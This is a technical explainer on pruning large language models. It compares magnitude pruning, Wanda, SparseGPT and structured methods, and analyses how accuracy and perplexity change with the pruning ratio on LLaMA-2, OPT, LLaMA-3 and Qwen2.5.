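# Structured and unstructured pruning of large language models: how the pruning ratio affects accuracy and robustness

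## What pruning removes and how the damage is measured

Pruning makes a trained neural network smaller by removing some of its parts. In a large language model, those parts are made of weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training so that the model can predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) reports that a model with 175 billion weights takes up at least 320 gigabytes and needs five graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Removing weights saves memory and sometimes time, but it also damages the model. It is an open question whether accuracy falls steadily as more weights are removed or holds up until some point and then drops.

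*A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) traces pruning back to 1988. For most of the time since, researchers pruned a network and then retrained it at length to repair the damage. This is very expensive for models with billions of weights, so recent work studies how well pruned models perform without that retraining. Much of the detailed evidence concerns two older open models from Meta, OPT (2022) and LLaMA-2 (2023), which researchers have measured at more pruning ratios than most of their successors.

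### Inside one transformer layer

Current language models are mostly transformers, which means a stack of layers built to the same plan. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, has 28 of them and makes a convenient example. The model represents each token as a vector of 3,584 numbers, a length known as the hidden size or embedding dimension. Each layer reads that vector, computes a correction and adds the correction back on:

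$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

The plain $x_l$ in this sum is the skip connection. Because of it, a layer that does nothing leaves the vector as it was.

The correction comes from two blocks in turn. The first, attention, lets tokens draw on one another. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, write one attention "head" as

$$\text{head}_i = \text{Softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V_i$$

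where $Q_i$, $K_i$ and $V_i$ (queries, keys and values) are the input multiplied by three learned matrices, and $d_h$ is the width of the head. The softmax turns the match between one token's query and another token's key into a share of attention, and the head returns the values mixed in those shares. The block then lays the outputs of all heads side by side and multiplies them by an output matrix. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads, each 128 numbers wide, but only four key heads and four value heads, so seven query heads share each key-value pair.

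The second block, the feed-forward block or MLP, treats every token separately:

$$\text{FFN}(X) = \big((XW_{\text{up}}) \odot \sigma(XW_{\text{gate}})\big)W_{\text{down}}$$

The up matrix expands the 3,584 numbers to 18,944. The gate matrix produces another 18,944, which pass through a function $\sigma$ that maps strongly negative values to nearly zero. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each gate value scales the matching value from the up matrix. The down matrix then brings the result back to 3,584 numbers. Each of the 18,944 positions in the middle is a neuron. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, brought this three-matrix design into transformers, where the older block had two matrices. The design is now common, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

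### What each kind of cut does to the matrices

Unstructured pruning, the finest-grained kind, sets individual weights to zero anywhere in a matrix without changing the matrix's shape. The share of zeros is called the sparsity. Ordinary graphics processors still multiply by those zeros, so any speedup depends on special software or hardware. Semi-structured pruning is a compromise that places the zeros in a regular pattern. In the 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and some Nvidia chips can use this regularity to compute faster. The 4:8 pattern zeroes four of every eight, which allows slightly more choice about where the zeros fall.

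Structured pruning removes whole units, which makes the matrices smaller. Removing a neuron means deleting one row from the gate matrix, one row from the up matrix and the matching column from the down matrix. All three must be deleted together, or the shapes no longer fit. (Xu, Shi and colleagues lay out the matrices with rows and columns swapped, but the operation is the same.) In Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron accounts for 3 × 3,584 = 10,752 weights.

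Removing an attention head deletes its slices of the query and output matrices, along with its key and value slices if no other head uses them. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven query heads share each key-value head, so a key-value head can be removed only when all seven of its query heads are removed.

A hidden dimension is harder to remove on its own. The skip connections carry the same 3,584-number vector from the first layer to the last, so deleting one position means trimming every matrix that reads from the vector or writes to it, including the embedding table. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) reduces the damage by first rotating the vectors. It multiplies them by an orthogonal matrix and undoes the rotation at the next step, which by itself leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The rotation puts the directions with the least variation in the last positions,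 which the method then deletes.

The simplest edit is to remove a whole layer, which deletes its function $f_l$ and sets $x_{l+1} = x_l$ (*Prune, Update and Trim*, 2026). Pruning can also remove only part of a layer. *2SSP* (Sandri, Cunegatti and Iacca, 2025) first deletes neurons from the feed-forward blocks, then drops entire attention blocks while keeping the rest of each layer.

### Why "20 per cent pruned" is ambiguous

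The configuration file for Qwen2.5-7B on Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, gives the sizes needed to count its weights. In each layer, the feed-forward block has 3 × 3,584 × 18,944 weights, about 203.7 million, and the attention block has 29.4 million. Over 28 layers, that makes 5.70 billion feed-forward weights and 0.82 billion attention weights. The embedding table has a row of 3,584 numbers for each of 152,064 vocabulary entries, 545 million in all, and a separate matrix of the same size turns the last vector into predictions. The total is 7.62 billion. Qwen's model card lists nearly the same figures, 7.61 billion in total and 6.53 billion without the embeddings.

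The feed-forward blocks are therefore 75 per cent of the model, and deleting 20 per cent of the neurons deletes 15 per cent of the parameters. Other units convert at quite different rates:

| "20 per cent" of the… | What goes | Share of all 7.62 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| weights in attention and feed-forward matrices | 1.31 billion entries become zero | 17.1% |
| neurons | 3,789 of 18,944 in every layer | 15.0% |
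| query heads | 6 of 28 in every layer | 2.0% |
| hidden dimensions | 717 of 3,584 throughout | 20.0% |
| layers | 6 of 28 | 18.4% |

(Six of 28 is the nearest whole number to a fifth, at a little over 21 per cent.) As the row for heads shows, removing a fifth of the heads removes almost none of the weights, whatever its effect on accuracy.

The first row needs a caveat, because studies of unstructured pruning usually leave the embedding table and the output matrix unpruned. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), who describe the method Wanda in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, justify this by noting that the remaining matrices hold about 99 per cent of the parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has a large vocabulary and separate embedding and output matrices, they hold 86 per cent, so "50 per cent sparsity" removes 43 per cent of the model's parameters.

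The same neuron pruning ratio also removes a different share of the weights in different models. Pruning a fifth of the neurons removes 13.8 per cent of a layer's weights in LLaDA-8B, against 17.5 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, because LLaDA-8B has narrower feed-forward blocks and full-size attention. The LLaDA-8B sizes come from *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing.

The nominal pruning ratio can be slightly off. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, prune neurons in 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models and keep the remaining number divisible by 128, because graphics processors handle such sizes efficiently. Their "20 per cent" therefore means removing 3,840 neurons per layer, or 20.27 per cent. Memory use fell from 14.26 to 12.16 gigabytes, or 14.7 per cent, about the drop expected from removing that many neurons. Sandri and colleagues, by contrast,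 set a target for the whole model and let the numbers of neurons and attention blocks follow from it. Removing 25 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B through neurons alone would mean deleting a third of them. The two studies' ratios therefore need to be converted before they are plotted on one axis.

### One-shot pruning and calibration data

Most published curves of performance against pruning ratio come from one-shot pruning, which prunes a trained model in a single pass with no retraining afterwards. Some one-shot methods still change the weights that remain. For example, SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh) recalculates them layer by layer to keep each layer's output close to the original, while Wanda leaves them unchanged.

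Both kinds of pruning need a way to decide which parts of the model matter least. Most methods run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model and measure what happens inside it. A unit seems dispensable if its activations stay small on that text. Under Wanda, so does a small weight that receives weak input. A common choice of calibration data is 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages, or about 262,000 tokens in total. By comparison, Qwen (2024) trained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens.

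The amount of calibration data seems to have only a small effect. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) varies it from 32 to 256 sequences at 50 per cent sparsity. Over that range, perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) fell from 15.5 to 13.8 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 17.2 to 16.1 for Qwen3-4B. Most of the improvement had appeared by 128 sequences.

The content of the calibration sample matters much more than its size, at least at high sparsity. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used SparseGPT to prune LLaMA-3.1-8B to 60 per cent sparsity with different samples of the same size. The model calibrated on C4 kept 0.4 per cent of the dense (unpruned) model's score on programming tasks, while the one calibrated on equal parts of general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics kept 52.3 per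 cent. A curve of accuracy against pruning ratio therefore depends partly on the calibration text.

### Perplexity, multiple choice and exact match

Researchers most often report perplexity. The model reads a text it has not seen, and at each position the test records the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

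A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends heavily on the text. Sandri and colleagues measured 5.36 for the unpruned Mistral 7B on Wikipedia articles and 8.13 on C4. A pruned model's perplexity is therefore informative mainly when compared with the unpruned model's on the same text.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a steady rise in loss can look like a threshold when plotted as perplexity. Suppose that each further step of pruning adds 0.5 to the loss, taking it from 1.7 to 2.2, 2.7 and 3.2. The loss rises in a straight line, but the perplexities are 5.5, 9.0, 14.9 and 24.5, which bend upwards on a graph only because of the scale. Some papers avoid this by reporting the loss itself, as Shazeer did under the name log-perplexity.

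Multiple-choice accuracy comes closer to measuring what people want from a model. Benchmarks such as HellaSwag (pick the sensible continuation) and PIQA (pick the physically sensible way to do something) supply the options, and the usual test software takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Because the model only has to rank the right option first, without writing anything, the probability it assigns to that option can fall a lot before the score changes. Guessing earns 25 per cent with four options and 50 per cent with two, so a pruned model that scores 52 per cent on PIQA is barely better than guessing.

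Exact-match accuracy is a harsher measure because the model must write out a solution and only a correct final answer counts. Siam and colleagues score mathematics this way, by checking the expression that the model puts in a box at the end. Small errors compound over a worked solution. If a solution needed 100 tokens in a row to be right, and each was right 99 per cent of the time independently of the others, the whole solution would be right 37 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per token, that falls to 13 per cent. Real solutions are more forgiving, since a model can phrase a step in several ways or correct itself, but the example makes it plausible that a pruned model could score well on multiple choice and poorly on arithmetic. Exact match also misses some failures. Siam and colleagues count an answer as correct even if the model then repeats itself indefinitely instead of stopping,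 a failure they call a trap and count separately.

Averages over several benchmarks can hide how much calibration matters. Xu and colleagues found that four calibration strategies, including the C4 sample and the mixed one, were within 2.85 points of each other on average commonsense accuracy. Yet the C4 and mixed strategies differed by about 52 points on programming, as noted above.

### Two kinds of robustness, three kinds of threshold

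Papers on pruning use the word "robustness" for two different properties. Siam and colleagues use it for how much of a model can be removed before its performance falls, or robustness to removal. Cheng and colleagues use it, as is common in security research, for how well a network withstands adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make it fail. Input robustness covers these attacks as well as noisy or unfamiliar text. Pruning need not affect robustness to removal and input robustness in the same way. Cheng and colleagues suggest that redundant features give an attacker more ways to make a network fail. If so, moderate pruning could in principle make a model harder to attack, though the same redundancy is presumably what lets it survive pruning. A pruned model could also keep its benchmark scores while becoming easier to fool.

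The term "critical threshold" is used even more loosely. Sometimes it means a tolerance that researchers have chosen. Ashkboos and colleagues, for instance, report how far they can slice models while keeping more than 90 per cent of the dense model's performance. That is useful to know, but even a straight declining line crosses 90 per cent somewhere, so nothing special need happen inside the model at that point.

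Siam and colleagues use the phrase for a turning point, a ratio beyond which each further step of pruning does clearly more damage than the steps before it. This is a claim about the shape of the curve, so unlike a tolerance, it can be false. But the bend may come from the scale used to measure the damage, as with perplexity, and an experiment that prunes in steps of five percentage points can't locate it much more precisely than that. Its position also depends on whether the ratio counts neurons or parameters: a bend at 20 per cent of the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B is at 15 per cent of its parameters.

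The strongest reading borrows from physics, where a phase transition is an abrupt change of state at a critical value, such as water boiling or a magnet losing its magnetism as it heats up. Physicists can recognise one by the scaling laws that hold close to that value. In a small system the change is spread over a range of values, and it sharpens as the system grows. If a pruned network has a real phase transition, several measures, not just one, should change abruptly at about the same pruning ratio, and the change should be sharper in larger models.

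It matters in practice whether a paper has found a tolerance, a turning point or a phase transition. A tolerance shows how far one model could be pruned with one method on one test, and a better method may allow more pruning. Past a turning point, the next step of pruning does more damage than the last, but the turning point may be at a different ratio for another task. A phase transition would suggest that a change in the network as a whole causes the failure. Even then, the critical ratio might differ between models, just as iron and nickel both lose their magnetism abruptly but at temperatures about 400°C apart.

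## Removing single weights from LLaMA-2 and OPT, from 10 to 80 per cent

Unstructured pruning gives every weight a score and sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero until the model reaches the target sparsity. The published curves for LLaMA-2 and OPT mostly compare magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT, which differ in how they score weights and in whether they change the surviving weights afterwards.

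### How each method chooses

Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute size, $|W_{ij}|$, and usually compares weights within each matrix. It needs no calibration data. It relies on small weights adding little to the output, which holds as long as the inputs are of similar size. In large language models, the inputs vary widely. Sun and colleagues point out that in models above roughly 6 billion weights, a few hidden features grow to about 100 times the typical size, and that setting those features to zero makes predictions much worse. A small weight that multiplies one of these features can therefore matter more than a large weight elsewhere.

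Wanda therefore multiplies the weight by the size of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$. $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ across all calibration tokens, and its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Wanda compares scores only among weights that feed the same output, so at 50 per cent sparsity every output loses half of its connections. On LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of LLaMA-2-7B, this grouping alone lowered perplexity at 50 per cent sparsity from 7.95 to 7.26 with Wanda's score, and from 17.29 to 13.41 with plain magnitude.

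A small example shows how the two scores can disagree. Take one output, $y = 0.1x_1 + 0.4x_2 + 0.8x_3$, and suppose the inputs have these norms on the calibration text:

| Weight | Size | Norm of its input | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| $w_2$ | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| $w_3$ | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 |

Magnitude pruning deletes $w_1$, the smallest weight, and Wanda deletes $w_2$. A weight's Wanda score equals the size of the change in $y$ over the calibration text when that weight is deleted. Deleting $w_2$ changes $y$ by 0.8, while deleting $w_1$ changes it by 2.0.

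SparseGPT also takes into account how well the other weights could stand in for the deleted one. For each matrix it tries to solve

$$\min_{M,\widehat{W}} \lVert WX - (M \odot \widehat{W})X \rVert_2^2$$

where $W$ is the original matrix, $X$ its inputs on the calibration text, $M$ a mask of ones and zeros, and $\widehat{W}$ the adjusted weights. In words, the sparse matrix should give nearly the same outputs as the dense one. Finding the best mask and the best weights together is intractable for large matrices, so Frantar and Alistarh approximate it with a formula from 1993 called Optimal Brain Surgeon. If one weight $w_m$ goes and all the others in its row readjust as well as they can, the squared error and the adjustment are

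$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}, \qquad \delta_m = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}} H^{-1}_{:,m}, \qquad H = XX^\top$$

The quantity $\varepsilon_m$ is the weight's saliency, and SparseGPT deletes the weights with the lowest saliency. The diagonal of the matrix $H$ (the "second-order information") contains the squared input norms, and the other entries measure how strongly pairs of inputs vary together. If those other entries were zero, the saliency would reduce to $(|w_m| \cdot \lVert X_m \rVert)^2$, the square of Wanda's score, so Wanda in effect uses SparseGPT's criterion without the correlations between inputs.

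Suppose that $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, with a normalised overlap of 0.8, and that $x_1$ is unrelated to both. SparseGPT also deletes $w_2$, but it raises $w_3$ from 0.8 to 1.01 so that $x_3$ covers the part of $x_2$ that it can predict. This reduces the disturbance to the output from 0.8 to 0.48. However, deleting $w_3$ would now disturb the output by 3.04, up from 1.44 before this step, when $x_2$ could still have compensated for part of the loss. Each such adjustment uses up some redundancy, which is one reason to expect later deletions to hurt more than early ones.

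SparseGPT prunes a matrix in blocks of 128 columns. After choosing the zeros for a block, it adjusts the weights it has not yet reached. The matrix inverse makes it slower than Wanda. Sun and colleagues found that scoring LLaMA-7B took 203 seconds with SparseGPT and about half a second with Wanda. SparseGPT still takes much less compute than retraining, and Frantar and Alistarh pruned models of 175 billion weights in about four hours on one graphics processor.

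### OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B in 2023

Those runs showed that one-shot pruning could work on models of that size. On OPT-175B, magnitude pruning could remove about 10 per cent of the weights before perplexity rose significantly. At 40 per cent, perplexity on Wikipedia text exceeded 100, compared with 8.35 for the dense model. SparseGPT could remove 60 per cent with a rise similar to that from magnitude pruning at 10 per cent. On BLOOM-176B, an open model of the same period, magnitude pruning could remove about 30 per cent of the weights before perplexity rose significantly, and SparseGPT could remove 50 per cent.

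At 50 per cent sparsity, magnitude pruning gave OPT-175B a perplexity of about 43,000, while SparseGPT gave it 8.21, slightly better than the dense model. On PIQA, the magnitude-pruned model scored 54.7 per cent, close to guessing, and the SparseGPT model scored 80.6 per cent, against 81.1 per cent for the dense model.

Sun and colleagues tested the lower pruning ratios on OPT-13B, whose dense perplexity is 10.13. Magnitude pruning raised perplexity to 14.45 at 10 per cent sparsity and to about 9,000 at 20 per cent. Wanda and SparseGPT kept perplexity within 0.1 of the dense model's up to 30 per cent sparsity, and reached 11.4 and 11.2 respectively at 50 per cent.

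Frantar and Alistarh also found that larger OPT models lose less accuracy when pruned. When their results are converted to loss, pruning to 50 per cent sparsity with SparseGPT adds 0.29 for OPT-125M, 0.08 for the model with 2.7 billion weights, 0.02 for the one with 30 billion and nothing for the one with 66 billion. The trend isn't perfectly regular, as the 13-billion model does worse than the 6.7-billion one. Frantar and Alistarh only speculate that the cause is a greater number of redundant weights in larger models. Magnitude pruning doesn't follow this trend, and it damages the largest OPT model more severely than most of the small ones.

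### The LLaMA-2-7B curves

*Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the most complete set of numbers for LLaMA-2-7B. The researchers pruned the model in steps of ten percentage points and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text. The table gives perplexity with the loss in brackets. Sun and colleagues measured the figure for the dense model.

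| Sparsity | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.12 (1.63) | 5.12 (1.63) | 5.12 (1.63) |
| 10% | 5.17 (1.64) | 5.14 (1.64) | 5.14 (1.64) |
| 20% | 5.33 (1.67) | 5.23 (1.65) | 5.23 (1.65) |
| 30% | 5.79 (1.76) | 5.36 (1.68) | 5.34 (1.68) |
| 40% | 7.31 (1.99) | 5.64 (1.73) | 5.56 (1.72) |
| 50% | 14.9 (2.70) | 6.31 (1.84) | 6.09 (1.81) |
| 60% | 3,676 (8.21) | 9.23 (2.22) | 7.83 (2.06) |
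| 70% | 52,423 (10.87) | 57.2 (4.05) | 15.9 (2.77) |
| 80% | no valid number | 4,262 (8.36) | 50.2 (3.92) |

Removing 70 per cent of LLaMA-2's weights by magnitude pruning raises its perplexity above 32,000, the perplexity of a model that gives every token in the 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability.

Plotted as perplexity, Wanda's curve looks like a cliff somewhere after 60 per cent. The loss is more informative, and the added loss per step more informative still:

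| Step | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 30 to 40% | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 40 to 50% | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 50 to 60% | 5.51 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 60 to 70% | 2.66 | 1.82 | 0.71 |
| 70 to 80% | – | 4.31 | 1.15 |

Each ten-point increase in pruning raises the loss by more than the one before, until magnitude pruning has already ruined the model. The loss has no flat stretch followed by a bend, so the location of any turning point depends on the threshold chosen. If the turning point is placed just before the first ten-point step that adds at least 0.3 to the loss, multiplying perplexity by at least 1.35, it falls at 40 per cent for magnitude pruning, 50 for Wanda and 60 for SparseGPT.

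The difference between Wanda and SparseGPT depends on the limit, however. With a limit of 0.25, SparseGPT also turns at 50 per cent, and with a limit of 0.5, Wanda turns at 60. Magnitude pruning turns at 40 under all three limits. Wanda and SparseGPT differ more clearly in how fast the loss grows afterwards. Between 60 and 80 per cent, it rises by 6.1 with Wanda and by 1.9 with SparseGPT.

Ma and colleagues interpret their results as stable performance below 60 per cent and collapse under heavier pruning, which they liken to a phase transition. The magnitude curve could fit that description, because 5.5 of its loss occurs in a single step. SparseGPT's loss climbs steeply but too smoothly to fit it, at least at this resolution, with steps that grow by factors of 2.8, 2.8 and then 1.6.

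*Sparsity Limit to Prune Large Language Models for on-Device AI Assistants* (2024) searches in finer steps, applying Wanda to LLaMA-2-7B up to 90 per cent sparsity. It puts the limit at about 60 per cent, where perplexity is 10.05, just under twice the dense value. At 61 per cent, perplexity is just over twice the dense value. The limit therefore depends on the chosen tolerance for perplexity, and the models just above and below it are nearly the same.

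In the same preprint, the 60 per cent model gave fluent answers to two questions, and ChatGPT-4o, acting as judge, scored them only one point out of ten below the dense model's. But the pruned model wrote that "Guido van Rosenberg" created Python in 1990, while the dense model correctly named Guido van Rossum and a first release in 1991. Some of the pruned model's other outputs contained repeated tokens or a mixture of languages. Two questions are thin evidence, but they suggest that a pruned model with a perplexity of 10 can lose facts and still write readable prose.

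### How the calibration text shifts the curve

The SparseGPT and Wanda figures in the large table have an advantage built in. Ma and colleagues calibrated on WikiText2, the same collection of Wikipedia articles that they used for scoring. They repeated the runs with calibration text from the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles, and still scored on Wikipedia. Sun and colleagues, for their part, calibrated on the web pages of C4. Together these give three versions of the same curve:

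| Method and sparsity | Wikipedia | C4 | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 6.31 | 6.42 | 6.58 |
| Wanda, 60% | 9.23 | 9.71 | 13.5 |
| Wanda, 70% | 57.2 | – | 256 |
| Wanda, 80% | 4,262 | about 5,000 | 12,142 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 6.09 | 6.51 | – |
| SparseGPT, 60% | 7.83 | 9.58 | – |
| SparseGPT, 70% | 15.9 | – | 29.0 |
| SparseGPT, 80% | 50.2 | about 100 | 271 |

(Ma and colleagues do print Penn Treebank values for SparseGPT at 50 and 60 per cent, but they are identical to the values for the 4:8 and 2:4 patterns, which looks like a copying slip.)

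Below 50 per cent, the choice of calibration text has little effect. At 40 per cent, calibrating Wanda on newspaper text instead of Wikipedia raises its perplexity only from 5.64 to 5.67. At 60 per cent, the same change adds 0.38 to the loss, as much as going from 50 to 60 per cent adds with Wikipedia calibration, and at 70 per cent it adds 1.5.

The choice of calibration text is enough to move a turning point and change how the methods rank. Under the 0.3 rule, SparseGPT's turning point is 60 per cent with Wikipedia calibration but 50 per cent with C4, where going from 50 to 60 per cent worsens the result by 0.39. At 50 per cent, SparseGPT beats Wanda when the calibration text matches the test text, but does slightly worse than Wanda when both use C4.

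SparseGPT probably depends more on the calibration sample because it estimates much more from it. The down matrix in each LLaMA-2-7B layer has 11,008 inputs. Wanda computes one norm for each input, while SparseGPT computes the overlap of every pair, about 60 million numbers, and uses them to adjust the surviving weights. Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B to 50 per cent with a single calibration sequence. Wanda's perplexity was 6.53, barely above the 6.45 it reached with 128 sequences, while SparseGPT's was 8.63, compared with 6.53 with 128 sequences. Using different random samples of 128 sequences, all from C4, changed either method's perplexity by only a few hundredths.

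### Why a better method turns later

On LLaMA-7B, Sun and colleagues kept Wanda's method of scoring weights for removal and added updates to the remaining weights, like SparseGPT's. At 50 per cent sparsity the updates did not improve perplexity, which was 7.26 without them and 7.26 or 7.32 with them, depending on the order of operations. At 70 per cent they cut perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7. At moderate sparsity, then, a good score finds enough weights that the model can do without. At higher sparsity, pruning also removes weights that contribute to the model's output, and the result depends on how well the remaining weights can compensate.

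Results also depend on how well the surviving weights are adjusted after pruning. Ma and colleagues also tested ADMM, a 2024 method that recomputes these weights with an iterative optimiser. With Wikipedia calibration it reached 7.1 at 60 per cent, 12.1 at 70 and 29.2 at 80, better than SparseGPT at each ratio. Newspaper calibration removed much of this gain, raising the figure at 80 per cent to 157.

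Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* that deleting weights weakens a layer's output, and that the weakening accumulates from layer to layer. They repair some of this damage by rescaling each column of the pruned matrix, and then each row, until the spread of its weights around the original average matches that of the dense matrix. If pruning removed a tenth of a row's total squared spread, for example, the remaining weights would grow by about 5 per cent. The method uses no gradients, matrix inverses or retraining. On one layer of LLaMA-2-13B it took 5.4 seconds, against 4.9 for Wanda and 31 for SparseGPT.

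Yu and colleagues also alter the score. Wanda multiplies a weight by the norm of its input, so an input 100 times larger than usual counts 100 times as much. They use the fourth root of the input's variance, which brings that factor down to 10, and they lower the score further for inputs whose weights vary widely. The intention is to stop a few huge inputs from protecting all the weights attached to them, including useless ones. On LLaMA-2-13B, where the dense perplexity is 4.57, this produced the flattest of the four curves that they measured:

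| Sparsity | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.59 | 4.60 | 4.59 | 4.57 |
| 30% | 4.82 | 4.79 | 4.78 | 4.72 |
| 50% | 6.37 | 5.59 | 5.63 | 5.32 |
| 60% | 11.2 | 7.02 | 7.74 | 6.33 |
| 70% | 275 | 45.8 | 18.0 | 10.5 |

With the new method, the loss still rises faster after the turning point, but much less than with SparseGPT or Wanda. Going from 70 to 80 per cent pruning adds 0.51 to the loss, compared with 0.17 for the previous ten points. The same step adds 0.85 with SparseGPT and 1.87 with Wanda.

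All these runs prune every layer to the same sparsity, but layers differ a lot in how much pruning they tolerate. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Redundancy Pruning*, pruned one layer at a time with Wanda and left the rest of the model dense. In LLaMA-2-7B, pruning a single layer to 80 per cent sparsity raised perplexity by 0.09 to 1.34, depending on the layer. The layers near the beginning and the end were generally the most sensitive. OPT-6.7B had one far more fragile layer, where pruning to 60 per cent raised perplexity by 1.3, to 70 per cent by about 220, and to 80 per cent by about 32,000. Uniform pruning can therefore make a model like this collapse because of one layer, even though the others could lose more weights.

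Gao and colleagues prune all layers to a moderate level, then repeatedly remove more weights from whichever layer looks most redundant, judged by how few of its weights have unusually high Wanda scores. Dense LLaMA-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 in their test set-up, so their numbers compare properly only with one another. With Wanda, the uneven allocation made almost no difference at 50 per cent (6.81 against 6.92), but it lowered perplexity from 10.8 to 9.1 at 60 per cent and from 80 to 24 at 70 per cent. It also roughly halved the increase in loss between 60 and 70 per cent, from 2.0 to 0.95.

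Varying the pruning ratio by layer, rescaling, and updating the remaining weights all help mainly at high pruning ratios. This makes it hard to treat a limit of 60 per cent, or any other figure, as a property of LLaMA-2-7B. Part of the apparent limit comes from pruning all layers equally and leaving the remaining weights unchanged.

### LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5

Results on later models mostly cover one or two sparsities, with nothing as complete as the LLaMA-2 curves. Yu and colleagues measured several families at 50 per cent, again on Wikipedia text:

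| Model | Dense | Wanda | Yu and colleagues | Loss added by Wanda | Loss added by Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.12 | 6.41 | 6.19 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 6.14 | 9.86 | 8.17 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.85 | 10.60 | 7.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.12 | 3.98 | 3.81 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 2.86 | 5.80 | 5.18 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.88 | 5.22 | 4.79 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

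Among the small models, Wanda does about twice as much damage to LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 as to LLaMA-2. Magnitude pruning is worse still, with a perplexity at 50 per cent of 311 on LLaMA-3-8B and 395 on Qwen2.5-7B, against 14.9 on LLaMA-2-7B. Its turning point on the newer models must therefore come before 50 per cent.

Much of the damage from pruning can come from the scale of the remaining weights. On Qwen2.5-7B, rescaling the weights that Wanda had kept, without changing which ones it had deleted, lowered perplexity from 10.60 to 7.75 and removed about 70 per cent of the added loss. But rescaling is unreliable. On LLaMA-3-70B, rescaling Wanda's result raised perplexity from 5.80 to 6.83, and only rescaling combined with the new score did better.

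Yu and colleagues also report accuracy on multiple-choice tasks, where pruning with Wanda at 50 per cent lowers the score of Qwen2.5-7B by 13.4 points and that of Qwen2.5-72B by 5.1. Their LLaMA-2 accuracies call for caution, because the corrected half-sparse LLaMA-2-70B scores 70.8 per cent, above the dense model's 67.1, and the dense scores are identical to those that Sun and colleagues published in 2023. The most likely explanation is that the dense and pruned models were scored on different versions of the test.

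Gao and colleagues also pruned LLaMA-3-8B to 70 per cent. Starting from the same dense perplexity of 6.14, they got 122 with Wanda and 42 with SparseGPT. Pruning layers by different amounts lowered these to 63 and 35. Even at 35, the loss is 1.7 higher than in the dense model, so this model is far past any reasonable turning point by 70 per cent.

One possible reason is that newer models have fewer weights to spare. Meta trained LLaMA-3 on about 15 trillion tokens and LLaMA-2 on 2 trillion, so LLaMA-3 may store more information in a similar number of weights. None of these studies tested this explanation, and the two families differ in other ways, including their vocabularies.

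In the newer results, the finding from OPT that larger models are easier to prune holds for LLaMA-2 at higher sparsity, but not for LLaMA-3 at 50 per cent. When LLaMA-2 is pruned with SparseGPT and C4 calibration, the step from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.39 to the loss at 7 billion weights, 0.33 at 13 billion and 0.22 at 70 billion, so the largest model reaches its turning point at least one step later. At 50 per cent, Wanda adds 0.47 to the loss of the 8-billion-weight LLaMA-3 model and 0.71 to that of the 70-billion-weight one.

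## Removing neurons, heads and dimensions from LLaMA-2

Structured pruning damages LLaMA-2-7B at much lower ratios than zeroing individual weights. Deleting 20 per cent of the model's hidden dimensions with SliceGPT raises perplexity on Wikipedia text to about 6.5, slightly worse than the 6.3 that Wanda reaches after zeroing half the weights. Researchers accept the extra damage because smaller matrices run faster on ordinary hardware. Most of the published curves come from LLM-Pruner, FLAP and SliceGPT, which remove different units, repair the damage in different ways and define the pruning ratio differently.

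### LLM-Pruner: scoring coupled groups by their gradients

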